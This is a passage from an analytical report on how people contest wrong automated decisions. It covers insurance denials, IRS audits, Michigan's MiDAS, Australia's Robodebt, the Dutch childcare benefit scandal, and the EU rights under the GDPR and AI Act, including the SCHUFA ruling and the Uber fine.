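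The court has not decided who is right. Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims, and those that survive rest on contract. According to UnitedHealth's plan documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, but the plaintiffs say software made them. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, a magistrate judge told the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether it was meant to replace doctors, and how the company rewarded staff who used it. The company does not have to hand over the source code, the underlying data or the tool's rules. Since August the two sides have also disputed whether UnitedHealth may add a late defence to the claim that customers overpaid for their insurance. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order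 Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027, four years after the complaint. A patient facing discharge next week needs an ordinary appeal, but the lawsuit may reveal how the denials came about, which thousands of separate appeals would not.

### Tax audits that end in silence

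In the cases discussed so far, the person could object after an institution made a decision. In an audit by mail, she has to respond before the decision is made, and failing to respond counts against her.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to help choose which tax returns to audit. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues used names and places of residence to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025). Using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the tax year 2014, they found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The range reflects the uncertainty in estimating race.

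Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. To see whether more frequent errors by Black taxpayers could explain it, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing returns. Selecting those with the most unpaid tax would not have led the IRS to audit Black taxpayers more often than others. Their audit rate did tend to rise when the objective was to avoid audits that find nothing to correct, or to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. The choice of objective matters more here than the accuracy of the prediction. In 2023 the IRS acknowledged the problem and said it would substantially reduce audits of this credit.

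A taxpayer cannot appeal against being selected for an audit. The IRS sends her a letter asking for proof, for example that a child lived with her for more than half the year, and disallows the credit if she does not reply. John Guyton and co-authors studied these audits with IRS records in 2018 and found that most disallowances followed undelivered mail, no reply or an insufficient reply. Few were based on positive evidence that the person did not qualify.

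Some people who stay silent know that their claim was wrong, but older research by the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, suggests that many were entitled to the money. A 2004 study found that 43% of people who asked the IRS to reconsider a disallowed credit got some or all of it back. In a 2007 survey, more than a quarter of people under audit had not understood that the letter was about an audit. Those with a representative were almost twice as likely to keep their credit, though some of that advantage probably isn't due to the representative's help, since representatives may take on better cases.

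Unanswered audit letters can also distort the agency's own data. Suppose, using invented figures, that the IRS audits 100 people in each of two groups, and that 30 in each group made a wrong claim and lose the credit. If 10% of the honest people in the first group and 50% in the second don't reply, and so lose the credit too, the audits will appear to find 37 wrong claims in the first group and 65 in the second. A model trained on these results would select the second group for audit more often, even though both groups were equally honest. To avoid this, an agency has to record unanswered letters separately from confirmed errors, or train the model on random audits in which investigators follow up with everyone.

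### Can AI write the appeal?

Language models can draft a plausible appeal from a denial letter and a few medical records within minutes, and services such as Counterforce Health and Claimable now offer this to American patients. If the effort of writing stops people from appealing, such tools could raise the filing rate most among those who cannot afford a representative, but the available evidence does not yet establish that they do.

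The closest research concerns complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated from word patterns that AI helped write about 18% of the complaint text by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people have degrees, which is hopeful because new technology often reaches educated people first. Shin, Kim and Shin separately studied the same complaints and found that those apparently written with AI were more likely to win some relief from the company.

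Neither result shows that more people complained, because some may have used a chatbot to write letters they would otherwise have written themselves. People who use AI may also differ in other ways from people who don't, although experiments by Shin and his co-authors support the idea that clearer writing itself helps. The success rates that appeal services advertise may likewise reflect differences in who uses them, and in Medicare Advantage most appeals succeed anyway.

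The bigger limitation is that a drafting tool helps only people who have already decided to appeal. A taxpayer who doesn't realise that her letter is about an audit will not ask a chatbot to answer it. In the earlier example, a drafting tool could raise group B's filing rate from 20% to 40% at most, because the other 60% never learn of the decision or don't understand it. A convincing test would offer the tool to a random selection of people with new denials and compare their filing rate with that of people who weren't offered it. Cook County would be a good place to run the test, because appellants in minority neighbourhoods there are less likely to have a representative, and a free tool could do part of a representative's work.

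### Errors and appeals in one dataset

Most people in these settings don't contest decisions, but half of those who appeal in Cook County and four-fifths of those who appeal in Medicare Advantage win at least part of what they ask for. Professional help seems to matter in all three settings, though it was not randomly assigned in any of these studies.

The evidence conflicts on whether disadvantaged people do worse once they have filed. In Cook County, owners of cheaper homes do much worse, while owners in minority neighbourhoods do somewhat better than others with homes of the same assessed value. Avenancio-León and Howard's national evidence suggests that appeals contribute to racial inequality. Both findings on race can be true, because the national evidence compares individuals by race, while the Cook County evidence compares neighbourhoods after allowing for home value. But they would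 lead a county to different policies. It should examine its reviewers if minority owners lose good cases, and spend on outreach if they win but rarely file.

Choosing between those policies requires data on errors and appeals for the same people, by group. The insurers' published metrics don't include a measure of error or the patients' race or income. Elzayn and colleagues had random audits to measure errors and an estimate of race, but they studied whom the IRS selects, not who replies. Liu comes closest to having the necessary data. Cook County publishes its assessments, sale prices and appeals, and census data give the racial make-up of each block. For homes that sold soon after an assessment, a researcher could identify the over-assessed ones and count how many of their owners had appealed in each neighbourhood. This would give a true filing rate, although homes that sell are not typical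 and sellers may care less about next year's tax bill.

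## What happens when wrong decisions outrun the means to contest them?

People who appeal a property assessment or an insurance denial have a reasonable chance of winning, and the institution can usually process their appeals. But in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, public agencies accused people of fraud or sent them bills much faster than the appeal systems could correct the mistakes, and often took the money while a dispute was still open. Courts and official inquiries later examined all three programmes, so the evidence of what went wrong is unusually good, though only the Dutch programme used machine learning.

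### Michigan: fraud findings without officials

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. According to the Eastern District of Michigan, a federal trial court, when the software found a discrepancy in someone's records, it raised a flag, issued a questionnaire, decided the case and started collecting the money. It decided cases using logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), one rule treated claimants as having committed fraud if they did not return the questionnaire, and another did so if they ticked certain answers. Claimants alleged that the software spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who truthfully reported no earnings for a week without work seemed to be hiding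 income.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of them and found 93% of those to be wrong. In 2018, Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that a wider review had found errors in 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an official played some part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the officials helped.

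These are shares of accusations, not of honest claimants, so they do not give the wrong adverse decision rate. A wrong fraud finding also does not prove that the person owed nothing, since fraud requires intent and the agency may have overpaid some people because of an honest mistake.

The questionnaire was a claimant's main chance to respond before the decision. She had to say, for instance, whether she had intentionally provided false information, but the agency did not tell her why it suspected her, as the Eastern District of Michigan noted. The agency posted the form to her online account. MiDAS was checking claims up to six years old, so many claimants no longer drew benefits and had no reason to log in. According to the complaint in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), nobody emailed, wrote or telephoned to tell them about the form. A fraud finding ended any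 benefits at once. The agency could also add penalties of up to four times the overpayment and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Grant Bauserman saw his notices, which arrived in December 2014 and put his debt at $19,910. He protested online and on time. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund without a ruling on the protest. It declared its findings void on 30 September, three weeks after he filed a class action. Teddy Broe missed his notices because he had stopped using the account. The agency took his refunds as well, and at first rejected his appeal as too late.

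FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time in cases that did not involve fraud. Even when claimants won, they and their advocates sometimes took time off and travelled to a hearing, only to learn on arrival that the case was over.

In August 2015, the agency stopped using MiDAS alone to decide fraud cases. The following April, the state auditor still found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In 2017, the agency settled a separate federal lawsuit by agreeing to review old findings. By late that year, it had refunded about $21 million.

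Bauserman and Broe also got their money back but kept suing for damages. The agency argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline ran from the seizure of the money, not from the notice. The ruling saved both men's claims, and it matters to people who first learned of the accusation when their refund didn't arrive.

The larger ruling was the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority held that people can claim damages from the state for violating its constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The ordinary benefit appeal was inadequate here because the plaintiffs objected that the state had taken their property without notice or a hearing, and were no longer disputing their eligibility.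 Three of the seven justices dissented, two of them arguing that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The ruling allowed about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state settled a few months later for $20 million, or $500 each if all of them shared it.

Suing the officials who ran the system proved harder. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit allowed one due process claim in *Cahoo* to proceed because the right to notice and a prior hearing was clearly established. The Eastern District of Michigan later found that the forms did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud, but held that a trial was needed to determine how this had affected each plaintiff. In 2023 the appeals court gave the remaining officials qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they themselves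 violated a clearly established right. *Bauserman* avoids that obstacle by making the state liable.

### Australia: debts from an average

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In 2015, the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that looked for overpayments using tax office data on people's pay over longer periods. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the department averaged a person's pay over the fortnights of the period and compared the result with what she had reported. If the figures differed, she had to explain why. If she didn't reply, or the department found her explanation unsatisfactory, it demanded the money back with a 10% "recovery fee".

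Suppose, using invented figures, that a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half. The department averages her pay over the year and treats her as earning $500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $150, the department will conclude that it overpaid her by $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 over the half-year. But she reported her income correctly and was entitled to every payment.

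The method works for people whose pay never changes. Peter Whiteford, who studied it for the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that its errors fell on casual and part-time workers and on students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Officials had previously used the same data only as a lead. They picked the largest and most suspicious discrepancies and often asked the person and her employer for more information before deciding there was a debt.

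The department had no legal authority to rely on averages except as a last resort in very rare cases, and its own lawyers had warned in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Nearly every debt based on averaging was therefore legally wrong. Nobody knows how many people had actually been overpaid, because the department did not find out what they had earned in each fortnight. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, put the total at $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, some 381,000 of whom the government pursued for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors.

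Some recipients could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Markers on the department's files were supposed to exempt vulnerable people or get them more help, but the department applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed.

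Those who did dispute a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 first-level decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017 one member, Professor Terry Carney, held that an average of tax data could not legally prove a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing, but it sent written submissions instead of attending, and these ignored two of his questions. After the ruling, the department decided it had no grounds to appeal but continued averaging other people's incomes.

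The department could do this because first-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. A second-level appeal would usually have led to a published ruling. In May 2018 there was an internal recommendation not to appeal one case because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department's top official never heard about the adverse decisions, and Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

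A public court case ended the practice. In November 2019, in a legal aid office's test case for Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was invalid. It stopped raising debts from averages alone, and in 2020 it agreed to cancel or refund the existing ones and settle a class action for $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the first settlement, and the lawyers won an appeal to reopen it. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a judge approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026 for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each.

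In September, AAP News reported in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* that the payments were due before the end of 2026. Parliament exempted them from tax and income tests that month. Meanwhile, a company that had funded the class action was appealing over its own share, according to Caulfield's (2026) *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

### The Netherlands: a risk model and an all-or-nothing rule

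Dutch parents who use registered childcare can receive a benefit that covers much of the cost. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the amount later. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm, trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The applications with the highest risk scores went to an official, who knew that the score was high but not why.

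One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Non-citizens who live in the country lawfully can qualify for the benefit, so the tax authority did not need to treat citizenship as a sign of risk. It had also used nationality in its search for organised fraud. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Neither investigation measured how many extra checks the citizenship input had caused.

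The model affected which parents came under scrutiny, but the size of their debts depended on how officials and judges interpreted the law. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 a year and the benefit covered €10,000, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back from a parent who could prove she had paid only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. Some affected parents came to the authority's attention in other ways. In one case, it suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families that used the agency.

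Officials often asked parents for documents repeatedly without telling them which one was missing. Some parents later asked for their files and got pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Appeals could take years, and they rarely helped because the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blamed officials, ministers and judges, as well as parliament, which had passed the strict law and called for tough action against fraud.

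Journalists, a few members of parliament and the parents themselves forced the issue into the open, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Every parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000 and can claim more for larger losses, though these additional claims have moved slowly. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied and officials had recognised more than 40,000. These counts cannot be used to calculate the model's error rate, because they include only people who came forward, many of whom never had a high score. Statistics Netherlands found that single parents, people on low incomes and people with a migration background were over-represented among the victims.

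### When silence counts as guilt

In all three countries the agency acted on a suspicion and left the person to disprove it. Officials can defend this in simple cases, since a worker has her payslips and can produce them more easily than anyone else. But the defence is weak for pay from six years ago. In Australia the department had the power to get the records from employers but stopped using it.

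As in the IRS's audits by mail, putting the burden on the person makes the first decision depend on her ability to respond. Suppose that an agency queries a share q of honest people, that a share u of them do not answer, and that the agency wrongly rejects a share w of the answers it receives. The wrong adverse decision rate is then

e = q × (u + (1 − u) × w).

Suppose the agency queries 10% of honest people in each of two groups and rejects one good answer in ten. If 20% of those queried in group A and 60% in group B fail to answer, then 2.8% of honest people in group A and 6.4% in group B receive wrong adverse decisions, although the software flagged both groups equally often. If 50% of those wrongly decided against in group A and 20% in group B appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, as assumed earlier, the error rates fall to 1.7% and 5.4%. Group B's rate is then 3.2 times group A's,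 because the obstacles that keep its members from answering queries also keep them from appealing.

Poor notices make u and w larger. MiDAS notices did not state the suspicion that claimants had to answer. Robodebt notices at least gave an income figure, but recipients could see the error only if they realised that the department was spreading that income over fortnights in which they had not worked.

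### Why winning did not help the next person

The 431 tribunal decisions against averaging were about one for every thousand people with a Robodebt. The average debt was about $4,000, so if those cases were typical, giving up all 431 debts would have cost the department about $1.7 million of the $1.73 billion it was claiming in total. The department therefore had a strong financial reason to accept these losses quietly and continue the scheme.

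The department justified its conduct by pointing out that tribunal members disagreed, but 79% of the decisions that addressed averaging questioned it. An agency in real doubt about the law would have appealed one of those decisions to get an answer. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

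Something similar happened in the Netherlands in March 2017, the same month as Carney's ruling. The Council of State decided that the tax authority had wrongly stopped the benefit of one parent who used the Eindhoven agency. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had also wronged the other families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only during the parliamentary inquiry.

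Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring challenges, but monitoring helps only if someone outside the agency sees the results or the agency has to act on them. The Australian and Dutch cases show this limit, since lawyers inside both agencies had already identified the fault.

Australia's reforms try to use individual appeals to identify and address wider problems. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish first-level decisions with significant legal conclusions, and that the department bring such decisions to its senior officials. The body that replaced the tribunal in 2024 must by law publish those decisions and report systemic problems to ministers. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president can send an important case to a senior panel whose decisions other members must consider. A revived advisory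 council can investigate a pattern and have its report put before parliament.

Kyrou, a judge who led the old tribunal when he gave his speech, thinks it would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had these powers, more than two and a half years before the scheme's legal defeat. The prediction is plausible, since Carney had already identified the problem. But Kyrou concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle. The reforms also depend on somebody appealing first.

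### Why collective cases worked

Defendants have long avoided rulings by settling with individual plaintiffs. In an Australian test case that preceded Amato's, the government cancelled the debt of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, and then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. This is much harder to do in a class action, because paying one member leaves the other members' claims unresolved. A claim for damages is also harder to end this way, which is why Michigan's refunds to Bauserman and Broe did not stop their lawsuit.

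Collective cases also spread the cost of challenging a whole scheme, which few people would pay over a $4,000 debt. Amato's case was formally about one person's debt, but it served as a challenge to the whole scheme because a publicly funded legal office chose it for that purpose and argued it in open court.

People who miss out on individual appeals can miss out on group compensation too. About 125,000 people registered for the latest Robodebt payment, compared with about 433,000 who had received debts. Many of the others may not have qualified, but compensation that requires registration, like an appeal, reaches only the people who file.

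### Fixed rules and learned models

MiDAS and Robodebt are poor evidence that machine learning is inaccurate or impossible to understand, because neither used a learned model to decide cases. Anyone who knew the averaging rule could work out on paper why it failed. A reasonably trained model might have done less damage, since it could have learned that students often have uneven earnings and ranked their cases as low risk. But the accusations would still have been unfair if the department had sent them without checking.

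The difference between a fixed rule and a learned model matters most when errors need correcting. A fixed rule makes the same mistake in every similar case, so one published ruling against averaging was enough to condemn it for everyone. When a learned model wrongly flags a parent, her successful appeal establishes only that her own application was honest, because the next parent may have a high score for a different combination of reasons. In the Dutch case, neither the parent nor the official handling her file could see that citizenship had counted against her. The regulator found out because it had the legal power to investigate how the tax authority used personal data.

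## What rights to contest does European law give?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals in the European Union a right to contest some automated decisions. It has applied since May 2018 and, unlike the US Constitution, binds banks and employers as well as governments. The regulator that exposed the use of citizenship in the Dutch childcare model enforces it. Newer EU laws on AI, online platforms and platform work add to the rights it gives. These rights can help a person find out why she got an adverse decision, but they are much less help in finding out how often the system is wrong about people like her.

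### Article 22, clause by clause

The main provision is Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or ending their work qualifies, but showing them a different advertisement usually doesn't. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the paragraph as a prohibition, so a firm that makes such a decision breaks the law even if nobody objects.

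Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap because genuine human review takes a decision outside it. The EU's data protection regulators say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority to change the result and must really consider the case, so a rubber stamp is not enough. In the Dutch childcare case, an official decided each high-risk application, so the tax authority could have argued that Article 22 did not apply.

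The second paragraph contains three exceptions, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. An online lender might rely on the first exception and a tax office on the second.

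Under the third paragraph, a firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These rights resemble parts of the hearing in *Goldberg*, but they don't include an impartial decision-maker, because the challenge goes to the firm that made the decision. The firm normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the person can complain to a regulator free of charge or go to court.

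Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that a law authorises. The authorising law must itself contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A benefit claimant's case will usually fall under this exception, so the claimant depends more on national law than a refused borrower does.

The fourth paragraph restricts automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. It does not cover nationality, sex or age, so it would not have stopped the Dutch tax authority from using citizenship.

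Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention error rates. The preamble says firms should use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects, but it gives nobody a right to see whether a firm has done so.

### When a score counts as a decision

Many decisions involve two firms, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender turned down an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also maintained that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

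In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that the person would otherwise have no effective protection, because the duty to provide information about the score would fall on the recipient, which doesn't have it. The ruling places that duty on the firm that calculates the score.

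How strongly a lender must rely on the score remains unclear. The Court was told that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. In a hypothetical example, a lender that refuses 95 of every 100 applicants who score below some level plainly meets the test, but one that refuses 60 could reasonably argue that its staff decide. An applicant cannot work out this percentage from her own refusal, so whether she has rights under Article 22 can depend on statistics that only the lender holds.

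The same reasoning could apply where staff formally make the decision but follow a prediction closely. If a European insurer told its staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length, as UnitedHealth reportedly did, the target would be good evidence that the prediction was the real decision. Article 22 is less likely to cover a model like DWP's, because employees examine each flagged request without seeing a score, and a payment that arrives a day late is probably not a significant enough effect.

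### What explanation a firm owes

A separate article of the GDPR lets people ask a firm for the data it holds about them and, where it makes automated decisions, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

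The Court ruled that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It linked the explanation to Article 22, because a person who doesn't understand a decision can't effectively contest it. (Whether such explanations reveal errors in practice is a separate, more technical question.)

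Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a firm which thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure. This is a better compromise than the one in *Loomis*, where the defendant could check his own answers but nobody outside the company examined the formula. But the process is slow. CK's dispute over a €10 contract involved the Austrian data protection authority, two Austrian courts and the Court of Justice, and few people would pursue a dispute that far.

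The right is also limited to the use of the person's own data. Suppose that a credit agency wrongly gives a low score to 20% of reliable borrowers who have recently immigrated and to 5% of other reliable borrowers. A recent immigrant could receive a complete explanation of her score without learning either percentage. If the agency counts years of residence, she might learn that ten more years would have raised her score. That is a useful clue, but it doesn't show how many recent immigrants with low scores would have repaid.

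### The fine on Uber

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint with the French regulator on behalf of Uber drivers in France, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026, it fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far in a case applying Article 22.

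The complaint came from 171 drivers and the case covered incidents from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the software deactivated the accounts permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. It said Uber had since stopped both violations.

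Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. In Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours, were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber also told DutchNews it no longer deactivates accounts permanently by software alone. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that it never did, although the wording is the news site's and not Uber's.

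The argument that the fine is disproportionate is weaker than it looks. The fine amounts to about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers, but those are only the drivers removed for one reason in one of the five years. The count excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. EU law ties the maximum fine to the size of the company, not to the number of victims. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the penalty is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, less than half of the 4% maximum.

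The fine came six years after the complaint and does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. But the case shows the advantage of a prohibition over a right that each person has to exercise. The authority did not have to establish that any particular driver was innocent of fraud or had appealed, and the change in Uber's practice also helps drivers who never complained.

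For the same reason, we can't tell from the case how often Uber's software was wrong. The drivers couldn't have worked it out by comparing their files either. Suppose that 100 of the 171 complainants had belonged to one minority. That would be alarming if the minority made up 20% of Uber's French drivers, but not if it made up 60%. Even if the drivers knew that percentage, they would need to know how many of the suspicions were justified. A group can therefore use the right of access to find a suspicious pattern, but to calculate an error rate it needs the company's records and some independent check of them.

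### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its Article 86, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, fills part of the gap left by the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing. Article 86 applies when an institution bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if an employee takes the final step. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

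The right in Article 86 applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding eligibility for public benefits. A model that only screens benefit requests for fraud is a borderline case, because the list covers eligibility but does not mention benefit fraud. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so a fully automated loan refusal will mostly still fall under the GDPR.

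Article 86 would probably have helped the Dutch parents. A parent given an honest account of the system's role would have learned that the model had given her application a high risk score. But the article gives no right to contest the decision or have someone else review it. She would have had to use the explanation in an ordinary appeal, and until October 2019 the Dutch courts would still have upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

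It is uncertain when people can start using Article 86. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amended Act keeps 2 August 2026 as its general date of application but postpones the rules that classify and regulate Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the same dates for these rules, but neither mentions Article 86.

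Article 86 was not postponed, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that the right covers no systems until then. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that lawmakers postponed other provisions by name but not this one. The bank's argument seems slightly stronger, because "high-risk" has no legal meaning without the classification rule. A person who wants an explanation now would do better to rely on the GDPR as well, if she can.

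The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. If this limit covers Article 86, a bank that installed a scoring system in 2027 and left it unchanged might never owe an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The AI Act addresses group error rates more directly than the GDPR, because it will make firms produce some of the relevant figures. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases, and their instructions must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups on which it will be used. But those instructions go to the institution that buys the system, and Article 86 does not clearly entitle the person affected by a decision to see them. An amended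 Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain the documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems. A claimant's best route may therefore be to persuade such a body to request it.

The Omnibus also allows institutions that use high-risk systems, and firms behind other AI systems, to process data on ethnicity or health when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. DWP could compare its fraud model's results by age and nationality but had too little data to do so by ethnicity or disability. European agencies with the same difficulty now have clearer permission to address it. But the provision expressly "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so an agency can still choose not to collect the data.

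### The proposal to change Article 22

A second Omnibus, on data protection, is still going through the EU's legislative process. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A lender could then more easily argue that automation is "necessary" when it is only convenient.

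The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed their apparent removal from the Council's first compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Several more drafts followed, including the June text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their position on 21 October, which may differ from the first draft. Parliament is also divided. In its *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament had tabled to the GDPR and related rules. The original Article 22 remains in force until Parliament and the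 Council agree on a text.

The Commission also proposed letting firms refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. That may matter as much as the changes to Article 22, because Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, concludes that the Commission's plans would weaken employees' data protection rights. If a company could refuse a driver's request for evidence in a labour dispute, groups would find it harder to find even a suspicious pattern.

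### Stronger rights for users and workers of platforms

Two other EU laws give more detailed rights in narrower fields. One, the Digital Services Act, covers online platforms' decisions to remove a post or suspend an account. The platform must give reasons and say whether it used automation. Except on small platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. She can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, usually at little or no cost to her, but its decision does not bind the platform.

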